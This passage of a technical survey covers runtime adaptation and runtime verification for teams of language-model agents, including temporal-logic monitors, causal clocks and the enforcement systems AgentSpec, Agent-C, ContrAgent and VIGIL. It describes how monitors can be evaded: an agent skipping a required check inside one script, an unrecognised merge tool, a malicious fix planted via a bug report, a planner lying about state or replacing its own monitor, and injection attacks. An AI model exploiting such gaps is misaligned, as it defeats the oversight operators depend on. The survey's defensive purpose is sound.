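Jia and colleagues extend this kind of undo to agents in separate processes, but only for things that the system alone can modify and restore. Removing the Coder can undo its channels and registered tools, but it cannot recall a release that customers have installed. For such actions, the system can delay the action until its record is safe, or compensate afterwards, for instance by publishing a corrected release.

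Rolling back also reconfigures the system while tasks are in progress. By then, some patches carry the new Coder's labels, so the gate has to apply the same conditions in reverse.

### The adaptation loop

The conditions above determine when the gate may make a change. Research on self-adaptive software also covers how a system decides that it needs one. The standard design in this field is the *MAPE-K loop*, which Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM described in 2003. One part of the software monitors the system, analyses the results, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge for all four activities.

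This knowledge usually includes a *runtime model*, a description of the running system that software keeps current as the system changes. For the release team, it would contain the graph of agents, channels and rights, along with the tasks in progress. The past and future links in version consistency are also part of a runtime model. Baresi and colleagues create these links only when an update is due, and in their tests the remaining bookkeeping increased response times by less than 2%.

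The replacement of the Coder could go through the loop as follows:

1. **Monitor.** Ordinary code counts the test results and finds that 9 of the Coder's last 20 patches failed. It also compares the runtime model with the processes that are actually running, because every later check relies on that model.
2. **Analyse.** The team's goal is for at most a quarter of patches to fail, and the current rate is 45%. Twenty patches are a small sample, so a probabilistic model checker might first estimate whether a change would help.
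3. **Plan.** The planner proposes a Coder with a newer model. The gate applies the proposal to a copy of the runtime model and checks the invariants, for instance that the new Coder has a live monitor and no more rights than the old one.
4. **Execute.** The gate blocks first requests and waits until the old Coder is free. It then follows the order that Wermelinger describes: cut the old links, remove the old component, create the new one and link it. Finally, it transfers the state and releases the waiting requests.

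The loop continues after the replacement, and the next 20 test results show whether the new Coder is better. Step 3 checks only the final structure, so the gate still needs the condition in step 4 to protect the tasks in progress.

### Stating what a transition must preserve

Ji Zhang and Betty Cheng introduced a notation in 2006 that covers the behaviour before, during and after a change. They extended linear temporal logic, a language for properties of traces, with an *adapt operator*:

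φ ⇀[Ω] ψ

A trace satisfies this formula if it can be cut into two parts so that the first part satisfies φ, the rest satisfies ψ, and the two states on either side of the cut satisfy Ω. The first part is finite, and a request still unanswered at its end counts as never answered. If φ includes "the Coder answers every request", the switch cannot happen while a request to the old Coder is pending.

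When the Coder is replaced, φ describes the team with the old version and ψ describes the team with the new one. The condition Ω compares the states just before and just after the switch. It could require that the new Coder's budget equals the old one's unspent units, and that no unfinished task that has used the old Coder might need a Coder again. Replacing the Coder immediately at 10:20 would violate Ω.

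Zhang and Cheng use the operator to define three kinds of transition. In a *one-point* adaptation, the system switches at a single moment after the request for the change. In a *guided* adaptation, the old behaviour continues under an extra restriction R until the switch:

(S ∧ (◇A ⇀[Ω₁] R)) ⇀[Ω₂] T

Here S is the old specification, T is the new one, and ◇A means that a request for the change arrives at some point. If R is "no task makes its first request to the old Coder", the formula describes the blocking strategy. In an *overlap* adaptation, the new behaviour begins before the old one ends, as when two Coders run side by side.

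A rule that must hold throughout, such as "only the Committer merges", is written outside the operator and applies to the whole trace. These formulas make the requirement for a smooth transition precise enough for a model checker or a monitor to check. An engineer still has to identify which tasks depend on the old labels, and Ω can miss dependencies the engineer doesn't know about.

### Language models in the loop

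Some recent agent systems contain large parts of this loop. In TacoMAS, a language model acts as the planner. The system by Sidik and colleagues also checks and tries out each change before making it.

Jia and colleagues measured what happens to agents when their tools disappear or change during a session. Their system, Logos, runs each tool in a separate process and notifies all other processes by broadcast when a tool arrives or leaves. They compared it with a version built on MCP and with one that runs everything in a single process. In 197 tasks, they killed the tool process partway through, and a watchdog restarted it a minute later.

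| Result with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Logos | MCP version | Single process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that survived | 197 | 197 | 0 |
| Calls to the dead tool | 0 | 1,212 | 189 |
| Correct final results | 42.5% | 36.0% | 1.5% |

The last row covers all 200 tasks in the benchmark, and the single-process result is partly due to the experiment's rule against sending any user instruction twice. In another test, which is more informative about changing systems, Jia and colleagues added a policy of holding each call to a missing tool until the tool was available again, much as the gate holds requests during a replacement. Correct results rose to 66.0% for Logos and 69.5% for the MCP version. Holding requests affected the results far more than the choice between these two architectures.

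They also added, removed and replaced tools on purpose in the middle of sessions. All 45 changes succeeded without restarting the main program. After a tool was removed, the model never called it in Logos, but called it once per session in the MCP version, which was still offering the old list of tools. A runtime model that is even one turn out of date can therefore cause an error.

In a further trial, GPT-5.4 wrote new tools, and the running system added them. Agents began using the new tool without a prompt that named it in 10 of 10 runs, and removal worked in 10 of 10. These results show that the system can reliably add and remove tools, but they provide little evidence about the Coder's case. The planned changes involved only tools without memory, so there was no state to transfer and no task could depend on an old label.

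### Unforeseen changes and untrusted planners

The classical methods assume that engineers know the possible changes in advance. Baresi and colleagues assume that the new version is correct and that the connections between components stay the same. Zhang and Cheng's formulas need a specification of the new behaviour. If a model invents a new kind of agent at runtime, nobody has established that the resulting team works, even with no tasks in progress, or written a state transfer function for it. Version consistency would still keep each task on one version, but that version might be wrong.

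Engineers can restore part of the assumption by letting the planner choose only among prepared changes, such as "replace the Coder with a listed version" or "add a Helper with these rights". For each change, they can work out in advance how to transfer state, when to switch and how to reverse the switch. The planner can still choose a bad change, and the team cannot adapt in ways that nobody prepared.

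Classical methods also rely on the planner being trustworthy. In the usual design, the adaptation loop is separate from the system it controls, and its planner is an ordinary program whose goals engineers set. If the planner is a language model that reads bug reports, an attacker could file a report claiming that the Security scanner is broken and suggest a malicious version as the repair. The release team's Orchestrator is also part of the team it changes, and could propose replacing its own monitor.

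The gate should therefore treat every plan as a request from an untrusted agent. It has to determine from its own records whether the Coder is free, since the planner might falsely report that no task needs it. The planner should also be unable to edit the runtime model, the prepared changes or the conditions for a switch. Even then, a compromised planner can waste money by repeatedly replacing the Coder, and each replacement may satisfy version consistency. A minimum interval between replacements limits this waste but slows the response when a new Coder is faulty.

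## Monitoring agents that did not exist when the monitor was written

The gate can check a new Helper's rights before the Helper starts, but only the trace shows whether the Helper later delivers its report. A monitor can check this during the run. However, engineers write the monitor before the run, so it has to cover agents that don't exist yet. If the agents run on different machines, the monitor also has to work without a complete record of their actions.

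### From a formula to a monitor

Linear temporal logic describes infinite traces, but at any moment a monitor has read only finitely many events. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts:

- *True:* every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula.
- *False:* no continuation satisfies it.
- *Undecided:* some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

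For example, ¬merge U pass means that no merge happens until the tests pass. The verdict starts as undecided, becomes true if a pass comes first or false if a merge does, and then never changes. Bauer and colleagues give an example of the same form, ¬spawn U init, which means that a C++ program starts no thread until it has finished its initialisation.

A program can turn any formula of this logic into a monitor:

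1. It translates the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata, which are finite machines that accept or reject infinite traces.
2. In each automaton, it removes the states from which no infinite trace can be accepted any more.
3. It lets both automata read the events. If the formula's automaton has no possible state left, the verdict is false. If the negation's automaton has none left, the verdict is true. Otherwise it is undecided.
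4. It combines the two into one deterministic machine and merges equivalent states.

For ¬merge U pass, the resulting monitor has three states, one per verdict. The method always gives a verdict at the first event that determines whether the formula holds.

In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues tried 97 formulas from a collection of common specifications. For 54 of them, the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length. The other 43 produced a monitor with a single state, "undecided". "Every task gets an answer" is a formula of this kind. A finite trace can't refute it, and can't confirm it either, because a later task may go unanswered. A monitor for one particular task is slightly more useful because it can report true when the answer arrives, but it can never report false.

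### One monitor instance per agent

For a single Helper, the rule "every spawned agent reports before the merge" is a small state machine. Spawning the Helper moves the machine from "not started" to "report due", and the Helper's report moves it to "reported". A merge in the "report due" state violates the rule, while a merge in any other state changes nothing.

With two Helpers, the formula would need separate events for each, and the construction above requires the full list of events in advance. Dropping the names doesn't help, because the trace spawn(a), spawn(b), report(a), merge would become spawn, spawn, report, merge, and the machine would treat a's report as covering b too. Dropping names can also cause false alarms. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) gives an example in which events about two different files look like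 a violation once the file names are removed.

*Parametric trace slicing* keeps the names in the trace but leaves them out of the state machine's input. In Roşu and Chen's *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011), an engineer writes a property P as if there were only one agent, then puts a binder in front of it to get Λa. P. The slice for agent a contains, in their original order, the events that name a and the events that name no agent. Here the slice for a is spawn, report, merge, and the slice for b is spawn, merge. Both slices include merge because it names no agent.

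The monitor can process the slices as the events arrive:

| Event | Instance for a | Instance for b |
|---|---|---|
| spawn(a) | Created, report due | |
| spawn(b) | Report due | Created, report due |
| report(a) | Reported | Report due |
| merge | Reported | Violation |

The verdict also identifies the agent that failed to report. The monitor doesn't have to store the slices, because each instance needs only its current state.

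An instance created late has missed the earlier events without names, although they belong to its slice. Roşu and Chen solve this with an extra instance that processes only those events, and a new agent's instance starts in the state that this extra instance has reached. In the rule about reports, merges before the spawn make no difference, so the monitor can start a fresh instance at each spawn. JavaMOP, a monitoring tool for Java, uses this shortcut where it can. According to *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017), JavaMOP generates the monitor's code from the specification, weaves it into the program, and sends each event to the right instances.

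Some rules involve two names, such as the rule that a Helper must not report on a directory that has changed since the Helper read it. The event read(d, h) names a directory and a Helper, change(d) names only the directory, and report(h) names only the Helper, so the monitor uses read events to determine which changes matter to which Helper. In the trace read(login, a), read(login, b), change(login), report(a), the slice for the pair (login, a) is read, change, report, which violates the rule. The slice for (login, b) is read, change, so b has not broken the rule and can still read the directory again before reporting.

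Roşu and Chen measured the overhead of monitoring a similar two-name rule, which forbids changing a Java collection while an iterator is stepping through it. In a program that uses iterators heavily, JavaMOP increased running time by 569% and memory use from 4.9 to 146.8 megabytes. RV, its commercial successor, increased that program's running time by 251%, but the increase was at most 8% for 11 of the 15 programs tested. Agents should put much less load on a monitor, because the model calls between events typically take seconds.

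Slicing works only if the events include the right names. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the general condition: an exact monitor exists if and only if any two traces that produce the same observations also have the same correct verdict. If an approval event doesn't include the name of its task, the monitor can accept approval for one task as approval for another.

### Deleting instances

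Once an agent has reported, no later event can violate the rule for that agent, so the monitor can delete its instance. This is safe only if the events carry permanent identifiers, because a new agent may reuse an old one's name.

An agent that ends without reporting needs different treatment. JavaMOP deletes a monitor instance when Java has removed all the objects that the instance concerns. Under the same policy, the release team's monitor would delete b's instance when b ends and miss the violation at the merge. RV deletes an instance only if that instance can no longer reach a violation. In the iterator example, RV can delete the instance once the iterator is gone, because only a further use of the iterator could break the rule. It has to keep the instance if the collection is gone but the iterator remains. RV would also have to keep b's instance after b ends, because a merge doesn't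 require any action by b.

A monitor can also use the end of an agent as an early warning. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) proposes analysing a Java program in advance to find where objects become unreachable, and notifying the monitor at those points so that it detects violations sooner. The release team's gate could simply add the event ended(b) to the trace. If b's report is still due at that point, the monitor can warn the team before anyone tries to merge.

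With these deletions, the monitor stores only the agents whose reports are due. Other rules need more memory. Roşu and Chen give the example of a server that must authenticate each key before using it. Without further information about the program, any monitoring algorithm has to store every authenticated key, because the program might use any of them next. Similarly, a rule that only registered agents may send reports requires a list of all registered agents. At 100 bytes per agent, a million agents would need 100 megabytes, which is manageable, but a system that runs for years would need an expiry date for each identifier. The monitor can also become slow, because it has to send every merge to every remaining instance.

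### Rules that compare agents

Slicing allows names only at the front of a property, so P cannot introduce further agents. This makes it hard to express the rule that two different agents must approve each version before it is merged. JavaMOP lets an engineer add variables and code to a monitor, which could count the approvers, but that code becomes part of the rule and must itself be checked.

First-order temporal logic allows phrases such as "for every agent" and "there is an agent" anywhere in a formula. MonPoly is a well-known monitoring tool for a version of this logic with time limits. In this logic, the rule about reports becomes:

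□(merge → ¬∃a. (¬report(a) S spawn(a)))

The symbol □ means "always", and S means "since". The formula requires that at every merge, every agent that has started has reported since. A monitor can evaluate it with a table of the agents whose reports are due. After the four events of the example, the table contains {a}, {a, b}, {b} and {b}, respectively. The table isn't empty at the merge, so the monitor reports a violation by b.

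The rule about two approvals is also a single formula, where ◆ means "now or earlier":

□∀v. (merge(v) → ∃a∃b. (a ≠ b ∧ ◆approve(a, v) ∧ ◆approve(b, v)))

In 2015, David Basin and colleagues extended this kind of monitoring to aggregates such as sums, which a rule about the total spending of all Helpers would need.

*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) describes the restrictions that came with this expressiveness in the MonPoly of that time. Requirements about the future needed a time limit, so MonPoly could check "every agent reports within ten minutes" but not "every agent eventually reports". Events had to arrive in order. Some alarms also came late. Suppose no merge may happen in the three minutes after a failed test, and the Committer merges after one second. MonPoly would report the violation only when the three minutes were over, which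 may be too late to stop the release.

First-order formulas are also poorly suited to rules about the structure itself. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) reports that graph patterns are awkward to describe in MonPoly, because the formula has to specify the order in which events create the parts of the pattern. First-order logic can't express that a path of any length exists between two agents, so the rule about untrusted text still needs the gate's graph search or its exposed marks.

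The two approaches overlap. Reger and Rydeheard identified groups of first-order temporal formulas that a program can translate into automata for slicing. An engineer can write a rule as one of these formulas and still run one small instance of the automaton per agent.

### When there is no single log

Each of these monitors reads a single sequence of events. Ferrando likewise assumes a central event layer and does not model distributed traces. But if the TestRunner and the Committer run on different machines, neither has a complete log, and the Committer can decide only from the information that has reached it.

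*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) builds this limit into the logic. An event is in the *causal past* of a decision if the deciding agent performed it earlier, or if a chain of messages leads from it to the decision. Causal Past Logic (CPL) lets a ZipperGen plan include conditions, called *guards*, that refer to these events and are evaluated by the deciding agent.

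Bollig's main example is very close to the release team. The Committer may merge a version, called the candidate, if this guard is true:

```
@TestRunner.candidate = candidate
and @Security.candidate = candidate
and @TestRunner((status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending) since status = passed)
and @Security((status ≠ critical and status ≠ pending) since status = cleared)
```

The expression @TestRunner.candidate is the version recorded at the latest TestRunner event in the Committer's causal past. The first two lines therefore check that both reviews concern the version the Committer is about to merge. The third line checks the TestRunner's own history up to that event for a pass with no later failure. The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" when it starts on a new version, so an old pass cannot count for the new one. The last line checks the Security scanner's history in the same way.

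If no information from the scanner has reached the Committer, the conditions about the scanner are false and the Committer does not merge. But the negated condition "not @Security(status = critical)" would then be true, so a guard that used only this condition for the scanner would allow a merge without any scan.

### Vector clocks and the update on receipt

Each agent's software determines which information is latest by keeping a *vector clock*, a list with one counter per agent. Each counter shows how many of that agent's events are in the causal past. The software also stores the values of the formulas and variables at each agent's latest known event. Every message carries a copy of the sender's clock and stored values.

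When a message arrives, the receiver's software does the following:

1. For each agent whose counter is higher in the message, it copies the message's stored values for that agent.
2. It sets each counter to the higher of the two numbers.
3. It adds one to the receiver's own counter, because the receipt is also an event.
4. It updates the receiver's data and evaluates the formulas, starting with their smallest parts.

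Step 4 needs only one stored truth value, not the full history. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the agent's previous event.

In the following run, the TestRunner produces five events. It starts its tests, records a pass and sends the result. After further tests, it records a failure and sends an update. The table leaves out the scanner and the messages that assigned the work.

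| Committer's event | Clock in the message (TestRunner, Orchestrator, Committer) | Committer's clock afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the pass | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Receives the merge proposal | (0, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 2) |
| Evaluates the guard | | (3, 1, 3) |
| Receives the failure | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 1, 4) |

Messages can arrive out of order without doing harm. If the update about the failure arrived before the message about the pass, the older message would have a lower TestRunner counter, so its stored values would not replace the newer ones.

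The stored values can also travel through other agents. For example, ordinary code attaches the TestRunner's status to the Orchestrator's messages, so the Orchestrator's model can't garble it on the way to the Committer.

Bollig proves that the value the monitor computes for each formula after an event equals the formula's value under the logic's definition. The proof shows, event by event, that the counters and stored values stay correct. Lean has checked the proof for a mathematical version of the monitor, but not for the Python program.

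The monitor adds little overhead in a small team. With four agents, the code-review guard took 0.05–0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send the data, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a test with an artificial formula, the data per message grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17.0 with 32. At that rate, the tree of 1,365 agents from the first section would need about 0.7 megabytes per message. Bollig notes that the clock can leave out agents that no formula mentions, which helps with the merge guard but not with a rule about every Helper.

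Language models can write at least simple guards of this kind. Bollig asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to write two workflows, three times each. One needed a value from a distant agent, and the other needed "since" at a distant agent. All six final workflows gave the expected results. In one run, the model first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, but its own tests exposed the error and it corrected the guard.

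### A failure that arrives after the merge

In the run above, the TestRunner had already found a failure when the Committer evaluated the guard. Its update had not yet reached the Committer, so the latest TestRunner event in the Committer's causal past was still the one that sent the pass. The guard was therefore true, and the Committer merged a version that had failed a test.

This is consistent with Bollig's theorem, because the logic defines the guard in terms of the causal past. A monitor that read a single log ordered by send time would have blocked the merge. But the Committer had no such log, and any rule that allows a merge based on the same messages would fail in the same way.

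The Committer could ask the TestRunner for its status before each merge. This catches the failure in the example, but a new one might occur while the reply is in transit. To rule this out, the TestRunner would have to stop testing that version between its reply and the end of the merge, or the Committer would have to wait for all planned tests to finish. Both options delay the work, and a lost message could block the team. If the team can easily undo a merge, it may be better to merge at once and have a monitor compare the logs later. For a release that customers install immediately, waiting is safer.

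### Clocks for a changing team

CPL assumes a fixed, finite set of agents, and its guards refer to them by name. It can therefore express "the TestRunner has passed this version" but not "every spawned agent has reported". To support spawning, it would need formulas about all agents, as in first-order logic or slicing, and a clock that can add and remove agents.

A vector clock can add a counter for each new agent under a new identifier. Removing a counter is harder. The older methods reviewed in *Interval Tree Clocks* (Almeida, Baquero and Fonte, 2008) usually require all active agents to agree first, so a single unreachable agent can prevent any removal. If no counters are removed and each entry takes 20 bytes, 10,000 finished agents add 200 kilobytes to every message.

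*Interval tree clocks* need no central list of identifiers. Each agent owns part of the interval from 0 to 1. An agent that starts another gives it half of one of its own parts, an operation called *fork*. When an agent finishes, another agent can take over its part, which is called *join*. If the Coder begins with the whole interval and starts two Helpers, the parts change as follows:

| Step | Coder | Helper a | Helper b |
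|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | | |
| The Coder starts a | 0 to ½ | ½ to 1 | |
| The Coder starts b | 0 to ¼ | ½ to 1 | ¼ to ½ |
| a finishes and joins the Coder | 0 to ¼ and ½ to 1 | | ¼ to ½ |
| b finishes and joins the Coder | 0 to 1 | | |

The clock also assigns a number to each point of the interval. An agent records an event by raising the numbers somewhere in its own part of the interval. A message carries the sender's numbers, and the receiver keeps the higher number at each point. One event is in the causal past of another if its number is no higher than the other's at every point. A new Helper starts with a copy of its parent's numbers, so everything in the parent's causal past is in the Helper's too.

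Almeida and colleagues simulated 128 active entities. With constant forks and joins, a clock averaged less than 2,900 bytes, and its size stabilised over time. With a fixed set of entities, it took up just over 170 bytes. A crash is harder to handle because the crashed Helper can't join another agent. Its part of the interval stays unused unless the team can establish that the Helper will never act again.

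Interval tree clocks could not simply replace the vector clocks in CPL. In Bollig's monitor, a counter of 3 for the TestRunner also identifies the TestRunner's third event. In an interval tree clock, the Coder may raise the numbers in a part that once belonged to another agent, so a number doesn't identify a particular agent's event. The monitor would need a separate table with a permanent identifier for each agent and the clock of its latest known event. The correctness proof would also have to change.

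The new clock would make it safe to delete rows from this table. Suppose the Committer's software has deleted a's row because a has reported, and then a delayed message arrives containing a row that still lists a's report as due. The software compares that row's clock with the Committer's own. If the row's event is already in the Committer's causal past, the row is outdated and the software ignores it. Otherwise, the row contains new information and the software adds it.

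Even with such a clock, the Committer can check only the agents whose start is in its causal past. In the trace spawn(a), spawn(b), report(a), merge, the Committer may decide before any information about b reaches it. It then merges because every agent in its table has reported, although b has not. The gate can prevent this if it alone starts agents and sends merge requests to the Committer, and if it starts no more agents after a request until the Committer has decided. Every spawn is then in the causal past of the request, but the team again depends on one central component, and new Helpers have to wait for each merge.

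## What a monitor can enforce on language-model agents

A monitor that only reads the trace can report that the Committer merged an untested version, but by then the merge has happened. To prevent it, the monitor must intercept the agents' tool calls and decide on each one before it takes effect. The properties it can enforce depend on what it can do to a run.

### Halting a run

The simplest enforcing monitor can only halt the run before the next action. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the trace so far. It can let an action through only if the resulting trace is acceptable, because the run might end there. It can halt the run only if the next action would make a violation certain, because otherwise it would stop runs that could still have complied.

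Schneider describes the monitor as an automaton, like the one for "no merge before the tests pass". It changes state with each action and halts the run if its current state doesn't permit the next action.

A monitor cannot enforce "every task gets an answer" by halting the run, because any task unanswered at that point stays unanswered. Adding a deadline, such as ten minutes, makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it by halting because it can't prevent the ten minutes from passing. Later refinements of the theory therefore separate actions that the monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time or the crash of an agent. A rule is enforceable only if the monitor can prevent every event that would turn a compliant trace into a violation.

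### Inserting and suppressing actions

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. These *edit automata* can enforce every safety property and some others. Suppose every merge needs an entry in the release log, and the Committer writes the entry after merging. The trace breaks the rule between the two actions. A halting monitor would have to forbid all merges, since the run might end before the entry appears. An edit automaton can hold the merge back until the Committer tries to write the entry, then carry out both.

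This works only if the Committer continues as though the merge had succeeded. A language model usually reads the result of one tool call before it chooses the next, and the log entry may need an identifier that the code server creates during the merge. The monitor cannot generate that identifier. In this case it is better to allow the merge and have ordinary code insert the log entry immediately afterwards.

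Insertion also helps when an answer is missing. If a Helper ends without reporting, the monitor can send the Coder the message "task failed". This satisfies the formal rule that every task gets an answer and lets the Coder continue, but the bug remains unfixed.

### Properties that a trace cannot settle

Some rules stay undecided after every finite trace, so a monitor can never confirm or refute them. One example is the rule that every failed test run is eventually followed by a successful one.

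Secrecy is difficult to enforce for a different reason. *Non-interference* requires that secret data have no influence on what an outsider can observe. Suppose a Helper reads customer records and then asks on a public forum, "Why does login fail for names with an apostrophe?" The Helper may have taken the example from a customer's record, or it may have thought of it while reading the code. The trace is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one would have to rerun the Helper with different records and everything else unchanged, then compare the posts. Because a language model's output is partly random, one would have to compare the probabilities of different posts under each set of records.

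A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no public posts after reading customer records". This rule is a safety property and prevents the leak, but it also blocks posts unrelated to the records. The gate's exposed marks involve the same tradeoff.

### Complete mediation and the meaning of events

The theory assumes that the monitor receives every relevant action and interprets it correctly. In practice, engineers have to make both assumptions true.

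*Complete mediation* means that no agent can act without going through the monitor. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap in mediation found while testing a monitor that checks agents against the written rules of their skills. One rule required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that did both without the check and without encrypting the archive. The monitor received only one event, the start of the script, so it missed the violation.

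The other requirement is to translate agents' commands and tool calls, which take many forms, into the actions that rules refer to, such as "merge" or "read a file". VIGIL does this with a catalogue of common commands and an analysis of scripts. It produces uniform events that contain the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and part of its output. When Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts arguments, the share of violations that VIGIL found dropped from 95.8% to 63.9%.

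If the monitor doesn't recognise a tool, it can miss a violation or block a legitimate action, depending on the tool's role in the rule. Suppose a rule allows an agent to merge code only after the tests pass. If a tool called publish_branch also merges code but the monitor has no translation for it, an agent can use it before the tests pass, because no merge event appears in the trace. If the unknown tool runs the tests instead, the monitor blocks a legitimate merge, because no pass appears in the trace.

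Spawning makes both conditions harder to meet. The monitor must cover a new Helper before the Helper's first action. The gate can ensure this by connecting the monitor in the same step that creates the Helper, but it cannot control an agent that the Coder starts from a command line. A Helper may also bring tools that nobody has translated into events. The safest policy is to block these tools until someone translates them, but this removes much of the benefit of adding tools at runtime.

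A new agent also has no history. If each agent has its own monitor, the Coder can read customer records and ask a new Helper to post on the forum, and neither agent's trace contains both events. A limit of 50 web searches per session also becomes 50 per agent. Copying the Coder's monitor state to the Helper when the Helper is created would help, but it doesn't cover records that the Coder reads later and passes on. A single monitor for the whole team solves this problem if it can obtain a single log of the team's events.

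### What current systems enforce

Four recent systems apply these ideas to language-model agents. They differ mainly in how much of the trace a rule can refer to.

A rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) consists of a trigger, some conditions and a response. For the release team, a merge could trigger a rule that checks whether the change affects the billing code and, if it does, requests a person's approval. The other possible responses are to stop the task, carry out a prepared action, or have the model reconsider.

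Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, such as to install untrusted software. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and AgentSpec flagged 333. Of the other 89, 58 were harmless because the agent had not done what the instruction asked. Excluding those 58, AgentSpec flagged about 91% of the programs. Reviewers then let 17% of the flagged programs run because those programs could do no harm. In tests with a household robot, AgentSpec prevented every dangerous task, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules came from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so these results provide little evidence about risks that nobody has described.

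*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose rules can specify the order of tool calls and refer to their arguments, earlier results and stored data. For example, a rule can require an online shop's agent to identify the customer by email before opening an order, and require that the order belong to that customer. While the model is writing a tool call, a logic solver checks whether the trace including that call could still be completed without breaking a rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call, or just the faulty part of it, and the model tries again. With commercial models, Agent-C has to request a whole new answer.

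Kamath and colleagues prove that every tool call Agent-C accepts keeps the trace compliant. But the limit on halting monitors still applies. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and the model stops with a file open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error.

The tests of Agent-C used τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customers of a shop or an airline, plus 34 new tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. In every run with Agent-C, the agent followed the rules and caused no harm. The table shows results for ordinary shop tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each action.

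| Protection | Runs that complied | Runs that complied and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

The perfect score follows from the proof and means that the runs satisfied the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them. The last column counts a task completed in breach of a rule as a failure, so it doesn't show that protection helps agents complete more tasks overall. Stronger models gained less on this measure, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising from 76.5% to 80.5%. But in the shop's adversarial tasks, the model caused harm in 29.4% of runs without protection and in none with Agent-C.

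*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and require the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor, ContrAgent, reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. ContrAgent can also track obligations, such as confirming each refund to the customer, until the agent meets them. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any pending obligations and records a violation if the agent still doesn't act.

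Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in data. With GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. A version with rules derived from the recorded attacks reduced attack success to 0.79%, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks. Across all 22 models in the study, 82% of the attacks that got past ContrAgent involved no malicious tool call. Some affected only the text of the agent's reply.

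VIGIL is particularly suited to rules that require several events to involve the same object. In one recorded run, an agent estimated a camera's motion and used the estimate to mark moving objects in a video. The rules required it to validate both the estimate and the final result, but it validated only the final result. Similarly, a rule for the release team could require the Committer to merge only the version that the TestRunner tested.

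Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with other methods on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. Progent restricts each tool call to a list of permissions.

| Method | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

AgentSpec found fewer than half of the violations here, compared with about 91% in its own tests, because many of these rules depend on earlier events. On two benchmarks where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and the best alternative scored within 0.3 points on F1, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms.

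The systems also differ in when they intervene and how much time they add.

| System | Point of intervention | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Before an action, after its result, or at the end of the task | 1–3 milliseconds to evaluate the conditions |
| Agent-C | While the model writes a tool call | 147 seconds per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B, an increase of 44% |
| VIGIL | Before a tool call | 4.38 seconds per run, of which 4.05 are for translating the rules |
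| ContrAgent | Before a tool call, and before its result reaches the agent | 0.16 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo |

None of the four papers reports a test in which an agent started another agent during the run. The figures therefore don't show whether these monitors would cover a new agent from its first action, interpret its tools correctly, or detect a violation that two agents commit together. Agent-C's formal model has a fixed set of tools and assumes that no other process changes the data its rules refer to. A Helper working on the same data could break that assumption between the check and the action, so the 100% result does not apply to the release team. ContrAgent can express limits on delegation depth and on data passing between agents, but Xiao and colleagues leave contracts for teams of agents to future work.

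### Who writes the rules

Someone has to turn a policy into formal rules, and all four papers use language models for at least part of this work. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for AgentSpec from examples. On new cases, these rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code. In the driving tests, they prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios, whereas rules written by people had prevented them in all eight.

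The model's rules were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad. A rule against deleting important configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. A rule about spilling liquids banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. A third made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

Newer models may do better. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for the online shop, and a small model performed exactly as well under these rules as under the handwritten ones, though they tested only one policy in one domain. Writing a complete model of a planning problem is harder than writing a few rules. On one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*.

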